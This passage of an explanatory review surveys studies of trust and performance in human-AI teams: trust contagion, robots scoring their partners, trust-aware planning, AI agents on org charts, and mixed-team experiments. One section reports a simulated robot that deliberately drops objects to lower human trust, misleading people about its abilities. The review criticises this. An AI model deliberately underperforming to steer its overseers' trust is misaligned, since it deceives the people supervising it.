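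People also pick up trust and distrust in an AI from their teammates. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams where a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI member. The attitude spread more readily if the teammate expressing it seemed trustworthy. Interviews can show how people explain such a change but don't measure its size.

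Listening to a reliable colleague is reasonable, but it can lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a cook is 80% sure the agent is reliable, or odds of 4 to 1. Then the agent gets an order wrong, which is three times as likely if it is unreliable. The odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. A colleague who saw the same mistake then says the agent can't be trusted. If the cook treats this as a second mistake, the odds fall to 4 to 9, or 31%. The cook could avoid this by asking what the colleague saw.

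### An agent that rates its partner

An agent may also need to judge how far it can depend on a person. In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) built a robot that did this in a simulated rescue mission at Delft University of Technology. For each type of task, the robot added two scores, one for its belief that the person could do the task and one for its belief that they would. Both scores started at zero and rose or fell by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on what the person did. For example, falsely reporting the location of a badly injured victim lowered each score by 0.4.

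The 120 participants had ten minutes to rescue six victims. Some got no information about how much the robot trusted them, and some saw only a bar chart of its trust. The others got one of four versions that also explained why its trust had changed, for instance because they had promised to help move an obstacle and hadn't come.

People rated their trust in the robot at 3.66 out of 5 on average when it didn't communicate its trust in them, and between 4.09 and 4.24 with the four versions that gave explanations, which also raised satisfaction. The bar chart alone made no significant difference to either rating, though it wasn't significantly worse than the explanations. Again, people's behaviour didn't match their ratings. All six groups complied with the robot's suggestions about equally often. Those who saw only the chart earned a higher competence score from the robot (0.80, compared with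 0.66 without the chart). They may have worked better, or just learned what the robot was scoring.

The study provides little evidence about how people respond to bad news, because the robot's trust in them was nearly always high. Most participants also had a computer science background, and different students built the different versions, so it isn't clear which features of the explanations mattered.

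Such a score could also penalise people for changing their minds. If someone promises to move a stone, then hears about a badly injured victim and goes to the victim instead, the robot may record only a broken promise, even though the decision was sensible.

### Choosing actions for their effect on trust

Chen and colleagues had a robot arm take people's trust in it into account when planning its actions. The arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or moves the object themselves.

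| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't see trust, so it treats it as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP, the kind of decision problem introduced at the start. It holds a belief over seven possible levels of trust. After each action, trust changes according to

new trust = α_e × old trust + β_e + random noise

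where *e* is what happened, such as the robot successfully moving a bottle. Chen and colleagues estimated α_e and β_e for each outcome from people's ratings. Trust then determines *b*, the person's own estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The chance that the person lets it try is

P(let the robot try) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

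where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. (In this last formula, e is the mathematical constant.) With the rewards above, this gives the following chances.

| Person's estimate that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

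The table shows why a robot that never fails should start with the bottles. A doubtful person will usually let it take them, and each success raises trust before the robot reaches for the glass. But letting the robot take a bottle reveals little about how much the person already trusts it. Someone at 90% trust is only 1.1 times as likely as someone at 50% to let it take a bottle, but 3 times as likely to let it take the can and 18 times as likely to let it take the glass.

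The researchers compared the robot that planned for trust with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. Both robots always succeeded. Among 201 people who watched videos online, those with the trust-planning robot intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm, they intervened 71% less often on the glass and never stopped it from taking the can. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

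Average trust over the task, however, didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The robot that went for the glass first gained more trust from each early success, which offset the effect of more frequent interventions. The robot that started with the bottles benefited from having enough trust by the time it reached for the glass. A robot with a fixed rule to start with the bottles might have done just as well, so the experiments are better evidence for that order than for tracking each person's trust. The evidence that trust predicts people's choices is also modest. The model that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

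*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) extends this kind of planning to what the person and the robot each believe about the other's intentions and abilities. In its experiments, correcting these beliefs improved team performance and people's trust.

### When a robot should lower trust

But if the robot is likely to drop the glass, the team does better when the person doesn't trust the robot with it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails with the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while stepping in is worth 0.

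The simulated robot could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see how the person would react. If the person stepped in, trust was already low and the robot didn't need to fail on purpose. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately dropped the bottles before reaching for the glass.

This plan depends on the bottles being nearly worthless. The researchers had cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3, so the robot gives up at most 0.9 points by dropping all three. Dropping them is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person lets the robot try the glass by more than 0.9 / 7.8, or about 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to lower that chance by about 38 percentage points.

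Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The runs involved no real people, so nobody knows how people would react if they learned that the robot had dropped the bottles deliberately. Dropping them also misleads people about what the robot does well. It is good with bottles, but someone who has watched it drop three may refuse its help with them next time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for trust can't represent a robot being good at one task and bad at another. They chose deliberate failure because their robot arm couldn't talk. An agent that can talk could instead warn the person that it will probably break the glass.

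### Putting an AI on the org chart

What companies call an agent can also influence how people treat it. In 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", then partly backed down after criticism (Fortune, 2026). The idea has spread to other organisations. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

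Wiles, of Boston University, and her co-authors at the consulting firm BCG then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors planted in them. The documents were the same for every group, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Among the 813 managers in the analysis, the stated author had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes.

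The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart.

| Outcome | Agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | No agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | 51% | −9 points | 62% | +0.5 points |
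| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

In relative terms, accuracy fell by 16% and requests for another review rose by 44%. Lin (2026), in a Taiwanese news report on a Harvard Business Review article about the study, gives 18% instead of 16% and doesn't mention that the effects were limited to this group. The accuracy score also penalises managers for flagging things that weren't wrong, so the 16% isn't strictly a drop in errors caught.

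Asking for another review could be a good decision. Managers who asked earned a bonus if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost money if they had caught more, so those who had reviewed the drafts less accurately had more reason to ask. In a real company, though, somebody else would have to do the checking.

The label "human employee" didn't produce the same pattern, so managers weren't simply treating ALEX-3 like a junior colleague. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and eventually blaming Steve for your own mistake.

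The result needs repeating, because the subgroup had only about 60 managers per label if the 23% share held among those who finished. These managers also worked at larger companies, more often in technology or finance, although Wiles and colleagues found that neither company size nor industry produced the same pattern. The experiment didn't measure trust directly, so managers may have felt less responsible for the drafts without trusting the AI more. The new label didn't make them more eager to adopt AI either, so this study found a drawback to the label and no visible benefit.

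### Does more trust mean better results?

More trust helps when people trust an agent less than it deserves. The robot that never failed lost points every time someone stopped it. The aviators scored about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time they left the automation on. But more trust made things worse when the robot was likely to break the glass.

Even well-founded trust can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to check it gets harder and more expensive. Suppose checking an order takes a cook one minute, and the restaurant pays a bonus for each mistake the cook finds. The bonus has to be worth ten minutes of the cook's time if one order in ten is wrong, and a hundred minutes if one in a hundred is wrong.

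When an agent fails, an explanation can repair trust or damage it further. Rui Zhang, who ran the Clemson experiments on proactive agents, and her colleagues tested this with 156 people in *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (2023). Explanations raised trust when an AI teammate had disobeyed an order, but lowered it when the AI had lied. An agent that disobeyed may have been acting in the team's interest, whereas explaining a lie confirms that it was deliberate. This is a single experiment, and it measured how people felt about the agent, which may not match whether they went on to use it.

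Repairing trust is only useful if someone has also fixed the fault. Suppose the agent used to be right about opening hours 70% of the time, and its developers say that an update has raised this to 95%. A cook who thinks this claim is as likely to be true as false should multiply the odds that it is true by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, after each correct answer. The cook needs eight correct answers in a row to be 90% sure that the claim is true. A single wrong answer divides the odds by six, which cancels about six correct ones, so a cook who is slow to trust the agent again after an error may be reasoning well.

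The agent can speed this up by showing the cook the cases it used to get wrong. If it was right about public holidays half the time before the update and is right 95% of the time now, each correct holiday answer nearly doubles the odds, and four are enough.

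## Do mixed teams coordinate and perform better than human teams?

Even when a cook trusts an agent exactly as much as it deserves, the two can perform worse together than the agent would alone. Suppose the cook alone gets 80 out of 100 orders right, the agent alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. The team does better than the cook, but the restaurant would make fewer mistakes if it left the orders to the agent.

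Studies of mixed teams therefore compare them with people alone, with the AI alone, or with whichever of the two does better. The last comparison is the strictest, because a team that beats the better of the two beats both. The relevant comparison depends on what the restaurant could do instead. If the law requires a person to check every order for allergens, the agent can't work alone, so only the comparison with people matters.

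"People alone" can also mean either one person working alone or a team of people. Giving an agent to a cook who works alone is a different decision from replacing one of two cooks with an agent, and an experiment on one may be weak evidence about the other.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. If cooks' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.64 is 6.4 points.

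| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Mixed team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Mixed team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the people | −0.54 |
| The same, where the people were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better partner alone. The last two rows show that this depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

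In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. Suppose the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On the hotel reviews, the AI is then right and the person wrong in 33% of cases, and the reverse is true in 15%. To beat the AI, the person has to be more than 2.2 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. With the birds, the person is more accurate than the AI. To improve on their own answers, they only have to be more than 1.6 times as likely to accept the AI's answer when it corrects a mistake as when it would introduce one.

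Giving people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Mixed teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when choosing between set options, but beat it by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, though the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results.

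These experiments are old by AI standards and their results varied greatly, but disappointing results have continued to appear. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes work in which Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists and did not get the expected gains. If the pattern in the table still holds, mixed teams will find it harder to beat the stronger partner as AI improves, because the AI will be the stronger partner in more tasks.

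### A person or an AI as the second member

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested what happens when an AI takes the place of a human partner. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work for 40 minutes with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. The pairs made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, write text, and choose or generate images on a shared screen. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI.

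People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people with a human partner, 5.8 compared with 3.9. But human pairs have two workers, and they produced more ads per team, 7.6 compared with 5.8 for mixed pairs. An employer who replaced one of two workers with the AI would get about a quarter fewer ads with half the staff.

Even the gain per worker may not come from the AI's help. No one in the experiment worked alone, and a person alone might also have made 5.8 ads. Human pairs worked on one ad at a time, and both partners had to confirm it. The AI couldn't submit ads, so its partner presumably didn't have to wait for its agreement.

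A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. The mixed teams' text scored 0.32 points higher than the human teams' text, and their images scored 0.14 points lower. The mixed teams' wording was less varied, perhaps partly because everyone in those teams worked with the same AI, while each human pair had two different people. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and how long people spent on the report.

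The AI also changed how people worked. They sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of these were about the task rather than friendly or emotional. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to the AI, compared with about half left to a partner in human pairs. The 58% is a rough estimate because the software credited the AI with any text of more than ten characters that appeared at once, which could include text the person pasted in.

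The experiment assigned AI partners at random, so it shows that the AI caused these changes in messages and edits, as well as the differences in text, images and variety. It doesn't show that the new way of working caused the better text. People who delegated more to their AI partner had better-rated text, less varied wording and fewer ads, but they chose how much to delegate. People who are used to AI might both delegate more and write better instructions.

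The same caution applies to the advice to keep messages to an AI businesslike. In their abstract, Ju and Aral attribute higher productivity in mixed teams to task-focused messages. But in their regression, a person who wrote to an AI partner only about the task would make half an ad more than one who never mentioned the task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Task-focused messages were more strongly linked to ad quality. In human pairs, friendly messages were associated with more ads, but pairs who worked quickly may have had more time to chat.

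### One or two people, with and without AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, included the missing condition of people working alone. Its 791 participants developed ideas for real products over one day in mid-2024. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. About half of the individuals and about half of the pairs had an AI tool based on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

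| Who worked on the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Two people with AI gained 0.39, less than the 0.61 expected if the benefits of a colleague and of the AI added up. They did not do significantly better than two people without AI (p = 0.24), and their average quality was barely higher than that of one person with AI.

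The AI seems to have partly filled the role of a colleague from another department. When people worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones. That difference disappeared when they used AI.

Pairs with AI did produce proposals in the top 10% more than twice as often as people working alone without AI, and the paper attributes this to combining AI with teamwork. But a pair uses two people's time. If two people had each worked separately with AI, each would have had a 7.7% chance of producing a top-10% proposal. The chance that at least one of them did so would have been 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%, almost exactly the same as for the pair.

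Somebody would then have to recognise the better proposal, and AI may make that harder. Every group came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while groups with AI did so about 37% of the time. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas because all five of their initial ideas were better.

The experiment can't show how much the people contributed in the AI groups, because the AI never worked alone. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI. The AI groups also received an hour of training in using it. So the results support giving AI to product developers, but they don't show whether people and AI together did better than whichever would do better alone.

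### When everyone has to act at once

Unlike the work on ads and product proposals, the task in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) couldn't wait while someone read a draft. Three people in virtual reality steered a spacecraft through a series of rings. One controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each had a different view. In 12 teams, an experienced member of the research team controlled the speed while posing as an AI called Alice, using a disguised voice.

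These teams passed significantly fewer rings than ten teams that knew all their members were human. The difference was clear on the smaller rings, which required closer coordination, but not on the largest. People working with Alice pressed their controls more often, although Alice was about as active as a human speed pilot. They may have been trying to correct for a partner they didn't trust.

Teams with Alice also talked less often and more briefly. This doesn't seem to explain their poor results, because the gap was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to talk. Trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, but the gap didn't close. This is another case where people's reports about a partner didn't match the team's performance.

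Alice was a person, so her lack of skill can't explain the result. Believing that a teammate is an AI may have been enough to change how people flew. But the cause remains uncertain, because Qin and colleagues tested few teams, didn't assign people at random, and tested the human teams before the teams with Alice. Alice also used an ordinary screen and keyboard, while the others wore headsets.

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, instead varied the speed of the partner, an *Overcooked* agent trained by self-play. In one study, 91 people played with the agent at its normal speed, where it acted on every frame of the game. In another, 85 people played with the same agent slowed to the pace of human players. The researchers compared both groups with 62 human pairs and with pairs of agents.

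At full speed, the mixed teams served 13% as many soups as the best unmixed teams. With the slower agent, they served 75% as many. Part of the improvement comes from an easier comparison, because slowing the agents also removed their advantage over human pairs. For example, if human pairs served 10 soups and fast agents served 40, a mixed team would reach 13% of the best score by serving 5.2. If the agents slowed down to 10 soups, a mixed team would reach 75% by serving 7.5. Its relative score would be almost six times as high, but it would be serving less than 50% more soups.

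How the teams divided the work is better evidence that speed matters. With the fast agent, people did more of every job themselves. The slow agent handled more of the onions while people concentrated on plating and serving. Even so, these teams served fewer soups than human pairs or pairs of slow agents.

The agent may have needed different training as well as a different speed. It had trained only with partners who acted as often as it did, not with slower ones like humans. Earlier *Overcooked* agents trained through self-play also developed conventions of their own that confused people, and slowing an agent down wouldn't fix that. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents with partners of many speeds.

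### AI members that people took for human

If believing that a teammate is an AI can hurt a team, hiding the AI might help. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for ten-minute text chats, without telling them that some members were AI. The groups ranked equipment for surviving a plane crash in the snow, discussed whom a driverless car should protect, or invented a film plot. Some AI members were supportive and others contrarian.

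People identified AI members as AI only 31% of the time and mistook human members for AI 28% of the time. In groups of two people and one AI, a supportive AI raised the rated quality of the discussion by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. A contrarian AI lowered it by about 0.9 standard deviations and made people feel less safe speaking up. The ratings covered the whole chat, so they may partly reflect the quality of the AI's own messages.

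Better discussion didn't generally lead to better work. People did each task alone before and after the chat, and their improvement was mostly the same with and without AI. The clearest exception was the survival task, where people who talked with a contrarian AI improved more than those in all-human groups. An agent that keeps objecting may make the discussion worse but still help people improve their answers.

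An AI can therefore affect a team even if nobody realises it is an AI, and its behaviour matters. Recognising it doesn't always do harm. In Ju and Aral's experiment, about 95% of people with an AI partner realised it was an AI, and their ads did as well as those of human pairs.

### Timing, separable work and predictability

The mixed teams did worst in the two tasks where members had to act together from moment to moment. Small errors add up quickly in such tasks. A spacecraft trial ended as soon as the team missed a ring, so a team that passes each ring 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten in a row, compared with 35% for a team that passes each ring 90% of the time. By contrast, a pair of advertisers that spoils one extra ad in twenty loses only that ad. Time pressure also limits how much people can fix by talking, as in the burger kitchen, where two-way messages lowered the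 score.

Being able to divide the work also seems to help. For example, an advertiser could let the AI write the text, then read it and choose the picture. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, which left the person to settle every disagreement. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so few experiments, the true effect could be well below zero or much larger.

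Timing can't explain all the differences, because the advertising teams produced better text but worse images in the same 40 minutes, with the same people and the same AI. This is probably because GPT-4o was better at writing than at judging pictures. The advertising and Procter & Gamble experiments both involved a lot of writing, which suits language models, so their better results may be due as much to the AI's skill as to the relaxed pace.

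Whether people could predict their partner is the least certain part of the explanation, because none of these experiments measured it directly. It would fit the spacecraft pilots' extra corrections, the clearer division of jobs with the slower *Overcooked* agent, and the game with Marvin, where teams did worse after an update that made the AI more accurate but changed where it made errors. An experiment could test this by stopping a game at random moments, asking people what their partner will do next, and checking whether the teams that guess well also serve more soup.
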